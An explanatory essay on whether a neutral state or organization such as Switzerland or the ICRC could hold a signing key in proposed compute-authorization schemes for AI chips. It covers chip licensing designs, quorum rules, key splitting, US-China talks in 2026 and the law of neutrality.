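# Neutral states and neutral organizations as holders of AI compute authorization keys

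## The weekly authorization signature and the case for a neutral signer

A compute authorization key is a secret number that would be used to sign permission for the world's large artificial intelligence (AI) chips to keep running. The keys are part of a proposal for slowing AI in an emergency. Manufacturers would build the chips to stop unless several separate bodies, the signers, signed a new permission each week. A signer could then cause a slowdown by withholding its signature. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described the weekly version in *d/acc* (2025), a post on his website, and left open who the signers should be.

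The signer could be a neutral state such as Switzerland, which stays out of other states' wars, or a neutral organization such as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works on both sides of them. Whether a neutral could fill this role is mostly a political question, but the engineering comes first because it determines what the signer would sign.

### Chips, keys and licences

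An AI accelerator is a chip that does a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at once, which is most of the work in training or running a large AI model. Nvidia's H100, a processor for data centres, is a common example. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 H100s as an example of how many a leading developer uses to train a system. It also explains that people who want to govern AI keep returning to chips because anyone can copy data and algorithms, but a chip is a physical object, and only a few companies can make the advanced ones. High-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule aimed at them would leave nearly all other electronics unaffected.

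The second ingredient is the digital signature. A signer has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may know. The signer uses the private key to compute a number *s*, the signature, from a message *m*. Anyone with *m*, *s* and the public key can then check whether the signature is valid. The check fails if someone changes even one character of the message, and nobody knows a practical way to produce a valid signature without the private key. A chip that stores only the public key can therefore verify that a permission is genuine, and a thief who takes the chip apart won't find the private key needed to sign new ones.

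Offline licensing puts the two together. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a detailed version, building on earlier reports by Aarne and colleagues and by Kulp and colleagues. A licence in his design is a small file that contains the identity number of one chip, a serial number and an allowance of clock cycles (the ticks that pace a chip's work). A regulator signs the file. When the chip starts up, it looks for a licence and checks that:

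- the identity number matches its own;
- the serial number is higher than that of any licence it has already used;
- the allowance is a sensible number;
- the signature fits the regulator's public key, which sits in the chip's firmware (its built-in low-level software).

If everything passes, the chip records the serial number so that the same licence cannot be used twice, and adds the allowance to a meter. The meter counts down as the chip works. When it reaches zero, the chip checks for another licence and halts until it has one. Petrie's sample licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in just under seven days.

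In this arrangement, a chip stops when its licence expires, so a regulator can halt it by not issuing a new one and doesn't have to send a "stop" command. The chip doesn't need a network connection, because the owner can get the licence by email and load it by hand.

Petrie describes several weak points in the design. An owner could try to load older firmware that has no meter, tamper with the wiring that feeds the meter, or stockpile licences ahead of a halt. Petrie expects physical attacks to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat across thousands of chips. If the regulator's private key leaked, chip owners could write their own licences, so he suggests that each licence require signatures from several regulators, or from some fraction of them, such as two thirds.

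Another weakness, which matters more for a neutral signer, is that the chip accepts any sufficiently recent firmware signed by its manufacturer. The firmware contains the list of public keys, so a manufacturer such as Nvidia, an American company, could issue firmware that recognizes different signers or none at all, either by choice or because a government compelled it.

### Buterin's soft pause

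Buterin published his post on 5 January 2025 in response to critics from the AI safety community, who thought his programme of building defensive technologies was too slow when superintelligent AI might be only a few years away. His first answer was legal liability for the harm that AI systems do. He would support the hardware scheme only if someone convinced him that liability was not strong enough. The scheme's goal would be to make possible what he calls a soft pause, a cut of about 90–99% in the world's available compute for one to two years at a critical period.

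Under Buterin's proposal, industrial-scale AI hardware, but not consumer hardware, would carry a trusted chip that lets it keep running only if all three required signatures arrive each week. The signers would be "major international bodies", at least one of them with no ties to a military, and any one of them could stop all the hardware by refusing to sign. The same signatures would be valid for all devices or for none, so the signers could not keep a favoured customer running while the rest of the world stops. In Petrie's design, by contrast, a regulator licenses chips one by one and can cut off a single smuggler. Buterin's chip could optionally also demand a cryptographic proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain, to address the obvious way to cheat, in which the signers secretly pass a set of signatures to one army.

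Buterin does not say how long withholding signatures would take to have its full effect. He writes of hardware "that gets produced", which means new chips, so older ones would keep running without permission. If the world's stock of AI compute tripled every year and nobody retired old chips, the share without the lock would fall to 1/9 after two years and 1/81 after four. The signers could then cut compute by 90% a little after the second year and by 99% a little after the fourth. A firmware update of the kind Petrie describes could shorten the wait, at least for chips that already have the right security features.

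Buterin wants an all-or-nothing lock mainly because he distrusts armed forces. He thinks militaries are the most likely source of a catastrophe with superintelligent AI, and he expects any government that passes a safety rule to exempt its own military and the companies that work closely with it. Officials can grant exemptions one at a time if they enforce a pause by legal order, but a hardware lock makes that much harder.

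He also thinks that rules about hardware will stay relevant longer than rules about models. California's SB-1047 bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and within months the Chinese developer DeepSeek had trained a leading model for a reported $6 million. He argues that the ability to pause would do developers little harm until there was an emergency, and that the nuisance of going online every week for a signature would create pressure against extending the scheme to home computers.

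Existing chip controls are mostly export controls, which Buterin sums up as "we trust our side, but not the other side". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that the United States should race to a decisive lead and then more or less force China to accept limits. Buterin considers this risky. If limits are necessary, he would rather apply them to everyone on the same terms and do the hard work of getting people to cooperate.

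He writes that both liability and the pause button "have holes in them" and are "only temporary stopgaps", because a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do now in about five years. The pause would allow time to build defences against cyberattacks, engineered diseases and manipulation.

Buterin names no signers, so he proposes neither Switzerland nor the ICRC. He mentions Switzerland once, near the beginning, as an image of a society that defends itself without a strong centre. His only criterion is that at least one signer have no military affiliation, which is different from neutrality. The ICRC would easily meet it. The Swiss state has an army, so a Swiss signer would probably have to be a civilian body at a distance from it. A civilian organization dominated by one great power would also meet the criterion without being neutral in any useful sense. Petrie doesn't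 specify the regulators either, but advises against giving the decision to chip manufacturers.

### Why a neutral at all

If the United States and China held the only two keys, either could stop everyone's chips, including its own, so the arrangement would treat them equally. But both signers would also be in the race. O'Gara and colleagues describe the resulting security dilemma: a party that suspects its competitor of breaking the rules fears falling behind if it keeps them, so everyone speeds up. Both signers might therefore keep signing despite a warning that would have made either of them stop if it had no rival. A third signer with no stake in the race could withhold its signature when the other two would rather continue. It might also help a government that privately wants a pause but cannot be seen to give in to its rival.

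This argument rests on conflicts of interest, which people who write about chip licensing already recognize in companies. Petrie would keep manufacturers out of licensing decisions because a firm that denies licences gets bad publicity. O'Gara and colleagues prefer government bodies to companies, arguing that commercial incentives sway governments less. But a government whose economy and armed forces rely on frontier AI also has a conflict of interest, and the American government is open about its own. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump told other leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). ("SI", for super intelligence, is his administration's term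 for AI.) A party without a frontier AI industry gains less from continuing, so it should find it easier to stop.

The military argument for a neutral signer is that a signer with no army in the contest has little reason to give anyone signatures secretly. This argument is weaker if chips accept only signatures that have appeared in public, because that requirement largely prevents secret authorization whoever the signers are.

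However, a neutral still gains something from continuing, though less than the competing states do. Swiss banks and hospitals use computing from the same kind of data centre as everyone else, and a cut of 90% or more would hurt them. A signer that bears only a small part of the harm from a halt might also withhold its signature too readily. Washington and Beijing could reasonably fear this more from a neutral than from each other, since each knows that a halt would hurt its rival as well. Staying out of wars also doesn't teach anyone to recognize a dangerous AI system. There is a decent case for having some signer outside the race, but it does not by itself show that the signer should be Switzerland or the ICRC instead of, say, a panel of scientists. A neutral would need to offer something the panel lacks, most plausibly a history of hostile governments trusting it.

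### What the chips can do in late 2026, and what the law asks of them

Designs for a lock are more advanced than any plan to use one. In 2024 Petrie estimated that engineers could produce a rough firmware version in about three months and a sturdier one in six, with a more secure hardware version following in two to four years. Based on Nvidia's documentation, he thought the H100 already had the most important features, although he could not tell how much protected memory was free to track used licences. As a precedent, he cites the restrictions on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia built into its own chips in 2021. He thinks that was probably harder, because those chips had to distinguish one kind of work from another.

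O'Gara and colleagues, reporting on a workshop of specialists held in August 2024, are more cautious. They list several unsolved problems: protecting chips against tampering by well-resourced attackers, possibly including states; privacy; cost; and the time it takes to get a change into mass production. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose offline licensing as one part of a global "Compute Pause Button", but they concede that some of their mechanisms are not ready to deploy, particularly those that need changes to hardware. Petrie's estimate of months is compatible with the workshop's open problems, because the difficulty depends on whom the lock must stop. A firmware lock that stops an ordinary smuggler may come quickly, but a pause between great powers needs a lock that holds against a government in possession of the chips,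 which is harder to build.

Engineers have made more visible progress on locating chips, though location software does not stop a chip from running. *The Chip Security Act*, a Center for AI Safety Action Fund page advocating for the bill of that name, cites working prototypes on H100 chips that locate a chip to within about 50 miles by timing a signal to and from it. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that in early December 2026 Nvidia announced it would require "neocloud" customers (firms that rent out AI computing) outside the United States to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits.

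Industry had resisted even this much. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's people had privately said tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. This is one congressman's account, but Nvidia's December announcement is consistent with it.

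The Chip Security Act would direct the US Commerce Department to require a way of checking that exported advanced chips have not ended up in countries such as China. It was close to becoming law in early December. Eastland reports that congressional leaders had agreed to add it and two other bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment.

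None of this amounts to a weekly lock. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026. Under that version, periodic on-site audits would count as a security mechanism, and the requirement covers chips that go to foreign countries or change hands within them, but not chips that stay in American data centres. Buterin wanted to get away from this one-sided approach.

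The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes a passage from the bill under which nobody may read the Act as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Commerce therefore could not use the Act to demand a weekly lock, but Nvidia could still choose to build one, and Congress could order one in a different law. People tend to overstate what the bill does about kill switches, and the group itself presents it as a ban on them.

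Nvidia argues in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that a built-in off-switch creates a single point of failure and would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption device with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers soon found serious flaws. It also compares a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

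Some of Nvidia's argument does not apply to Buterin's scheme. Nvidia is worried about controls that act without the user's knowledge and consent, but every buyer would know about a weekly lock. Its warning about single points of failure is sound, though. An attacker would need three stolen keys to forge an authorization, while disabling just one signer would stop the chips within about a week. Nvidia also points out that its processors are used in MRI machines and air-traffic radar, among other places. Because Buterin's scheme is limited to industrial-scale hardware, it would presumably exempt the processor inside a scanner, but it would still cover the cloud service that the same hospital may rely on.

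### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

A lock that binds everyone would need the agreement of the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, which began formal talks on AI in September 2026. At trade talks in Manhattan on 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), Bessent described this as a communication channel and nothing like a treaty, and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said export controls on AI chips were not up for negotiation. China's commerce ministry considered the exchange the two countries' first AI dialogue under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

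After Trump and Xi Jinping met later that week, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet next by November, and a bilateral channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a way to notify each other and discuss risks, far short of comprehensive AI governance. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September summit's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear.

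In a November speech before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports his account that the two leaders then agreed AI should not take major military actions autonomously. The Chinese readout promised more cooperation on AI, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

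Trump's position is unclear. He denounced global regulation at the summit, but Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report from the same day in which he said he and Xi both want regulations.

None of these accounts mentions a mechanism for authorizing chips, a shared pause or a third party with a key. That autumn, the United States was treating chips as something to deny China. In the week of the summit, the US Commerce Department again tightened China's access to them, including access through rented data centres abroad. The incident channel might one day carry the kind of warning a signer would have to act on, but as the two governments have described it, it runs only between Washington and Beijing and would not include a neutral signer.

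## What a neutral signer's key can and cannot decide

A signer in the weekly scheme decides one thing, which is whether to sign this week's message. Buterin leaves the format of the message open in *d/acc*, but a week under the simplest workable design would go like this:

1. On Monday, an official or a program prepares the message. It might read "Authorization 61: all chips may run until midnight on 14 March." It names no chip and no owner.
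2. Each signer checks the wording and decides. If it agrees, it signs the message and publishes the signature. If it disagrees, it does nothing.
3. Data-centre operators download the message with its three signatures and load them onto their chips. Each chip checks that all three signatures are valid and that it has not accepted authorization 61 before.
4. If everything passes, the chip resets its timer to the new date. If a signature is missing, the timer keeps running down and the chip stops when it reaches zero.

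When a signer withholds a new authorization, the chips keep working until the old one expires. The signer can change its mind before then without any chip having stopped.

Any signer can halt every chip by withholding its signature, but no single signer can keep even one running, exempt hospitals, or halt only a reckless developer's chips. A signer can also announce why it is withholding and what would persuade it to sign. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on how states could use locks of this kind, describes such bargaining as the main purpose of a mutual veto. States would rarely use the veto, but a state that had fallen behind in AI could threaten to use it unless the leaders slowed down or shared their technology. A neutral signer would have the same leverage, so the United States and China would have to trust it not to seek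 favours for itself.

### Three keys and eight outcomes

Suppose the United States, China and a neutral signer each hold one key. Each can sign or withhold, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. The result depends on the quorum, written *t*-of-*n*, meaning that at least *t* of the *n* signers must sign. Buterin's rule is 3-of-3. The table also shows the results under 2-of-3 and 1-of-3.

| United States | China | Neutral | 3-of-3 | 2-of-3 | 1-of-3 |
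|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| signs | signs | signs | run | run | run |
| signs | signs | withholds | stop | run | run |
| signs | withholds | signs | stop | run | run |
| signs | withholds | withholds | stop | stop | run |
| withholds | signs | signs | stop | run | run |
| withholds | signs | withholds | stop | stop | run |
| withholds | withholds | signs | stop | stop | run |
| withholds | withholds | withholds | stop | stop | stop |

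Under 3-of-3, the neutral changes the result only in the top two rows, where both rivals sign. In the other six, at least one rival withholds its signature, which stops the chips whatever the neutral does.

Neutrals typically carry messages or host talks between two parties that disagree. Under a 3-of-3 rule, where both rivals and the neutral must sign, the neutral's key has no effect when the rivals disagree, because one refusal already blocks authorization. It matters when both rivals want to proceed and the neutral thinks they are wrong. Refusing to sign then means opposing both at once, which is an unusual job for a neutral. One rival might be privately relieved, but neither would have an obvious reason to defend the neutral in public.

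The top two rows are also the usual situation, since two governments in a race will want to continue in most weeks. So the neutral's choice would decide nearly every week whether the world's new AI chips keep running, even if it signed routinely for years. Anyone who wanted to stop the chips, or to make sure they never stopped, would always have a reason to try to influence the neutral.

Under 2-of-3, the neutral changes the result in the middle four rows, where the rivals disagree and it has the casting vote. If China wants a halt and the United States doesn't, the neutral gives one of them what it wants whichever way it decides. The neutral and one rival could also stop the other rival's chips, but only by stopping their own too. The 2025 paper on security applications warns that with three blocs and a majority rule, two can collude and make demands of the third. The rivals can also outvote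 the neutral whenever they both want to continue, which is the case a neutral signer was supposed to cover.

A 1-of-3 rule gives the neutral the opposite power, to keep everyone's chips running on its own. Its choice would matter only if both rivals wanted to stop. The rule is useless for an emergency pause, but it makes sense for licences that apply to individual chips. If a licence from any one of several major states is enough, nobody can disable a particular owner's chips unless all of those states refuse.

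Lower quorums also make cheating easier. Under 3-of-3, a secret authorization for one army needs all three signers to cooperate, but under 2-of-3 the neutral and one rival could produce it on their own. Buterin's optional proof of publication would address this. Another remedy, from the same 2025 paper, is to keep each signer's key in a device that puts a serial number on everything it signs, so the signer cannot secretly approve two conflicting messages.

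### What happens when the signers disagree

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a broader proposal for controlling AI chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors the chip's activity and can check or enforce rules about it. A rule might block training runs above a certain size.

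They begin with a point against neutral signers. Ideally, they write, a trusted third party would carry out inspections and perhaps even enforce the rules, but it is extremely difficult to find or create one that all the major powers would trust with that authority. They want the hardware to do this instead. Someone still has to approve the rules that the hardware enforces, and the options they list range from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. For operating licences, they consider requiring signatures from all of a group of governments, from a majority or from any one of them, which are the three rules in the table.

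The basic design in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* uses two of these rules at once. Every "approver", meaning a major state or group of states, must sign any change to the chips' rules. Each set of rules expires after a fixed time, for example three months, and the chips lock down if nothing replaces it. But if the approvers cannot agree on new rules, a majority can extend the old ones, which is meant to prevent any single approver from holding the whole system hostage.

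So a deadlock stops the chips under Buterin's design but leaves them running under this one. A neutral approver could do little to stop the chips here, because the United States and China could extend the existing rules without it. It could not make the rules stricter either, because under unanimity the approver most willing to take risks sets the level of caution for everyone. The neutral could only block changes to the rules, including changes that would make AI safer.

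The design lets smaller states form a bloc that acts as one approver, on the grounds that they would otherwise have little motive to join. Nobody expects the bloc to be impartial, and it might not be if its members have their own commercial interests.

The paper also considers accepting the veto instead of designing around it. AI development could affect everyone, so perhaps it should need the consent of every major party. The paper says this would be more feasible if research chips were separate from chips that run finished systems, because a veto could then stop new development without interrupting existing services.

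When their authorization expires, chips could fall back to a restricted mode called the baseline ruleset. Petrie and colleagues suggest that this mode could let small groups of chips run anything, and larger groups run particular models that authorities had already approved as safe. This would make a neutral signer's veto much easier to use. A signer may approve against its better judgement if it knows that refusing will shut down hospital computing, but it has less reason to fear refusing if that only stops large training runs. But nobody can reliably force users to update the baseline, so any loophole in it would probably be permanent.

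### Accidents, grace periods and long pauses

Requiring every signature also means that one broken signing machine can stop the world's chips. Suppose each of three signers delivers its signature in 99.9% of weeks, so that it misses one week in about 19 years. Over a year, 3 × 52 = 156 signatures have to arrive on time. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one accidental halt is

1 − 0.999<sup>156</sup> ≈ 0.14, or about 14% a year.

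At 99% reliability, which would be respectable for many public services, it is 79%.

Under 2-of-3, authorization fails only if at least two signers fail in the same week. The chance of that is 3 × 0.001<sup>2</sup> × 0.999 + 0.001<sup>3</sup>, or about three in a million. Over 52 weeks, the chance is about 0.016%, almost a thousand times lower than under 3-of-3. But the second row of the table changes from "stop" to "run", so the neutral can no longer veto alone.

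A grace period keeps the veto and avoids most accidental halts. The signers could continue to sign every week, with each authorization lasting four weeks instead of one. Chips would then stop only if no complete set of signatures appeared for four weeks in a row. If missed weeks were independent, this would almost never happen by accident. But a fire or a court order can keep a signer from signing for weeks, so the risk depends on what share of failures last at least four weeks. If one in a hundred did, the yearly chance of an accidental halt would fall from 14% to about 0.16%.

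The drawback is that a deliberate halt also takes up to four weeks. That delay matters little in a planned pause of one or two years, but a great deal if a dangerous system is already running. It also gives both governments more time to persuade or threaten the neutral before any chip stops. On the other hand, it gives everyone time to negotiate, and a neutral may be more willing to withhold its signature if the chips don't stop immediately.

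Published designs vary widely in how long a licence lasts. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, suggests licences that last for days, long enough to restore a broken connection or deliver the licences by hand. The flexHEG design mentions one month for early versions and three months for later ones. It includes the expiry date in the signed message, so a neutral signer would have some control over how soon licences expire and could, for example, refuse to sign anything valid for more than a week.

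A neutral would also have to keep withholding its signature. If both rivals wanted to continue, a pause of one to two years would require it to refuse every week, 52 to 104 times in a row, under pressure each time. If its chance of giving in were only 1% a week, it would hold out for a year with probability 0.99<sup>52</sup> ≈ 0.59 and for two years with probability 0.35. The rivals might accept the pause after a few months, which would end the pressure, or they might get angrier.

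Restarting follows the same rule. After a halt under 3-of-3, the chips start again only when all three sign, so any signer can prolong a pause that another began. The designers could instead set different thresholds for continuing and restarting. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) models a similar rule, in which people affected by an AI agent vote on its supply of compute and the agent needs more support to start than to continue. The model excludes catastrophic harm, so it isn't a blueprint for a global pause, but the idea still applies. With 2-of-3 to continue and 3-of-3 to restart, a neutral signer could not begin a pause alone, but once it and one rival had begun one, it could block a restart until it was satisfied.

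### Splitting the neutral key

A single neutral holder gives an attacker a single target. The neutral key could instead be split among five neutral states or organizations, any three of which could sign.

The standard method works because three points determine a parabola but two do not. Someone picks a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the secret key, and gives each holder one point on it. Any three holders can combine their points to reconstruct the curve and find the key. With the right kind of arithmetic, two holders learn nothing about the key from their points. Newer methods let three holders compute a signature together without ever assembling the key, so the chip receives one ordinary signature.

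A simpler alternative is to store all five holders' public keys on the chip and have it count the signatures. The public would then see which holders had signed, so the holders would have to answer for their decisions, but an angry government could use the same information to decide whom to punish.

Suppose an outside power can capture each holder independently with probability *q*, where capture means controlling what the holder decides. The power controls the neutral key if it captures at least three of the five:

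*P* = 10*q*<sup>3</sup>(1 − *q*)<sup>2</sup> + 5*q*<sup>4</sup>(1 − *q*) + *q*<sup>5</sup>

If each holder's probability of giving in, *q*, is 0.3, the risk with a split key, *P*, is about 0.16, roughly half the risk of relying on one holder. If *q* is 0.6, *P* rises to about 0.68, which is worse than relying on one holder. Splitting the key therefore reduces the risk only when *q* is below 0.5, meaning that each holder would probably resist.

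The choice of three out of five also matters because an attacker may want either to force a signature or to block one. With a three-of-five key, either goal requires control of three holders. Raising the threshold to four reduces the probability of a forced signature to 0.03 when *q* is 0.3, but an attacker can then block a signature by capturing only two holders, which has a probability of 0.47. A government that fears an unwanted halt would therefore object to the higher threshold.

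Splitting the neutral key among five holders also makes accidental halts rarer. If each holder is 99.9% reliable, the neutral key almost never fails, and the yearly risk of an accidental halt when all three keys are required falls from 14% to about 10%. The remaining risk comes from the American and Chinese keys.

However, these capture figures depend on the holders being independent, which they probably would not be. A great power can put the same pressure on all five at once. They might use the same banks, rely on the same export market or buy their signing machines from one company. Five institutions in one country also share a government, which could bind them all with a single law.

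Suppose there is a 20% chance of a campaign against all five holders, during which each gives in with probability 0.9, and that otherwise each gives in with probability 0.15. The average risk per holder is still 0.3 (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15), but the risk of losing the key rises from 0.16 to 0.22. If all five always gave in or resisted together, the risk would be 0.30 and splitting the key would achieve nothing. These probabilities are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The record of how neutral custodians have responded to coercion is a better guide to *q* than any formula. But the calculation does show that five holders with different allies, suppliers and legal systems protect the key better than five similar ones.

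### What the chip has to get right

A signer's refusal matters only if the chip cannot reuse old signatures. Petrie's embedded off-switch uses random numbers to prevent this. He developed it as a more secure successor to his firmware lock, which relied on a few checks that a skilled attacker might defeat. The new design spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip, and each controls a small but essential part of the chip's work. Ten thousand of them would take up about 0.5% of a chip like the H100.

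Each block works independently. It generates a random 128-bit number and sends it to the authorizer, normally through the chip's owner. The authorizer signs a licence for that number and sends the licence back. If the signature is valid, the block tops up its usage allowance, which runs down like the meter in the firmware lock but starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on. Without an allowance, the block doesn't do its share of the work and the chip's calculations go wrong. An old licence doesn't work because it was signed for an earlier number, so the block doesn't need a clock.

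The drawback is that the signers have to answer every block separately. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each, and two licences per block per day. That would mean two billion licences a day, and under 3-of-3 every signer would have to sign all of them. Individual licences also make favouritism possible again.

Buterin's single message for all devices avoids both problems, but it cannot contain a different random number for every chip, so each chip needs another way to check that the message is new. The easiest is a counter, like the serial numbers on Petrie's firmware licences. But if each authorization adds a week of running time, an owner could leave some chips switched off for half a year, save 26 unused authorizations, and run those chips for 26 weeks after the signers had stopped issuing new ones.

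An expiry date solves this if the chip has the correct date, which requires a clock that its owner cannot slow down or reset. The design in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an early memo on the idea, therefore includes a tamper-protected clock and a power source that does not depend on the owner. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also lists accurate timekeeping among its requirements.

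The chip also has to keep the right list of signers. The neutral's veto matters when Washington and Beijing both want to continue, but they could then agree to remove the neutral from the list. A firmware update could do this in some designs, but Petrie's embedded design builds the public keys into the chip's circuits, so an update cannot change them. The two governments could still leave the neutral off future chips, but they could not easily remove it from installed ones.

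With fixed keys, however, every chip that required the neutral's signature would stop working permanently if the neutral lost its private key or someone destroyed it. Petrie recommends storing the keys in specialized secure hardware and keeping encrypted backups in several places, although each backup is another copy that could be stolen. He also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, which would limit the damage and allow a new signer to take over on later batches. But a signer that was no longer neutral would still have a veto over the older chips until they wore out.

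A halt would not stop older chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantees would displace them at the frontier of AI 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers begin work. They allow one to four years to change all the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the previous generation to become obsolete. States that can make their own chips could also leave the scheme by producing chips without the check. They could only do so gradually, giving others time to respond, and in 2025 no single state had the whole supply chain for frontier chips within its borders.

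The chips would mostly be in countries whose governments might want to defeat the lock. Petrie is mainly concerned with a secret private project that has about a billion dollars and is trying to unlock 10,000 chips or more. He treats a state working openly on chips it already holds as a more ambitious case. His defence relies on repetition, because an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks on each chip without damaging the working circuits beside them, and then do the same on the next chip.

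Visible traces of tampering are enough for some purposes. They can deter a government that wants to cheat in secret, but not one that openly defies a halt. Petrie and Aarne conclude that guarantees about future use need an enclosure that permanently disables the chip when someone breaks in.

If one of the rivals found a way to unlock its own chips, it could withhold its signature and stop everyone else's chips. The neutral signer could not help the others under a 3-of-3 scheme, because all three signatures are required.

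## What neutrality commits a state to

A neutral state's commitments come partly from law and partly from its own choices. *Neutrality* (2026), by the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (FDFA), distinguishes the law of neutrality from neutrality policy. The law of neutrality is a set of treaty and customary duties that apply while other states are at war with each other. Neutrality policy is everything else a neutral state does, in war or in peace, to convince others that it would stay out of a war.

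The law of neutrality covers wars between states, but not civil wars or military operations that the United Nations (UN) Security Council has authorized. It does not apply to the AI race between the United States and China, because they are at peace. During peacetime, it would neither require a Swiss signer to sign nor forbid it from withholding its signature. Withholding would risk the signer's reputation for impartiality, which is a matter of policy rather than law.

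The FDFA's *Neutrality and security policy* (2026) explains that, even in peacetime, Switzerland may cooperate with another country on defence only if that country is not at war and the arrangement creates no obligation or dependency that would make Swiss neutrality impossible in a later war. Swiss officials call this the anticipatory effect of neutrality. They apply it to activities such as joint exercises, but it is the closest existing rule for a standing role as a signer of compute authorizations.

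Under this rule, Switzerland could not promise the United States that it would always sign, because in wartime the promise would bind it to serve one side. A treaty that gave the United States and China the same rights and left Switzerland free to decide whether to sign would fit the rule much better. Dependencies matter too, since Switzerland would struggle to show that it could stay neutral in a war involving the United States if only an American company could repair its signing machine.

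### The duties in Hague Convention V

The main text on land war is the *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers and Persons* (1907), usually called Hague Convention V. Its first article makes neutral territory inviolable. In return, a neutral must not let belligerents (the states at war) move troops or supply convoys across its territory, set up military communication stations there or recruit fighters there. A neutral that uses force to keep them out does not commit a hostile act. So a belligerent could not lawfully send soldiers to seize a signing machine in Bern, although a panel of scientists with an office in Bern would have the same protection.

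The rules on trade are much looser. Under Article 7, a neutral need not stop exports to a belligerent of weapons or of "anything which can be of use to an army or a fleet". Under Article 8, it also need not stop belligerents from using telegraph and telephone cables or radio equipment, even if it owns them. But if a neutral does restrict any of these things, Article 9 requires it to apply the restriction impartially to both belligerents and to make sure that private owners of cables and radio equipment do the same.

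No article of Convention V forbids a neutral government from handing over weapons from its own stocks. The FDFA nevertheless lists not doing so among a neutral's main duties, and it regards the law of neutrality as part of customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Custom can also apply where the convention does not, since Article 20 limits the convention to wars in which every belligerent is a party to it.

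The neutrality rules written in 1907 do not cover a neutral that can switch off machines on a belligerent's own soil, so they can be applied to the signer only by analogy. A critic could compare the signature to weapons from state stocks, since a state would issue it and a belligerent's military data centres could not run without it. That comparison would rule out the role, because a neutral state may not supply weapons to belligerents even if it treats both sides equally.

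Article 8 is a closer match. The belligerents already own the chips, and the neutral hands over no goods when it signs. Its signature lets both sides keep using their chips, much as a neutral government may let both sides keep using its telegraph lines. On this reading, the neutral's only duty is to apply any restriction equally to both sides. A belligerent could still dispute this reading, so a treaty creating the role should state that a signature is not military support.

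### Whether a wartime halt would be taking sides

In Buterin's scheme, a signature authorizes every chip or none, so a signer cannot formally favour one belligerent, but a halt can still hurt one side more than the other. Suppose the leader in AI has 100 units of compute and the laggard has 20. If a halt cuts both by 95%, the leader has 5 left and the laggard has 1. The ratio is still five to one, but the leader has lost 95 units to the laggard's 19, and its lead has shrunk from 80 units to 4. The result is worse for the leader if the laggard has more chips without the lock, either old ones or ones it made itself. If 10 of the laggard's 20 units lacked the lock and all of the leader's had it, a complete halt would leave the leader with nothing and the laggard with 10.

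In peacetime, the leader would resent this. In wartime, it could accuse the neutral of disarming it.

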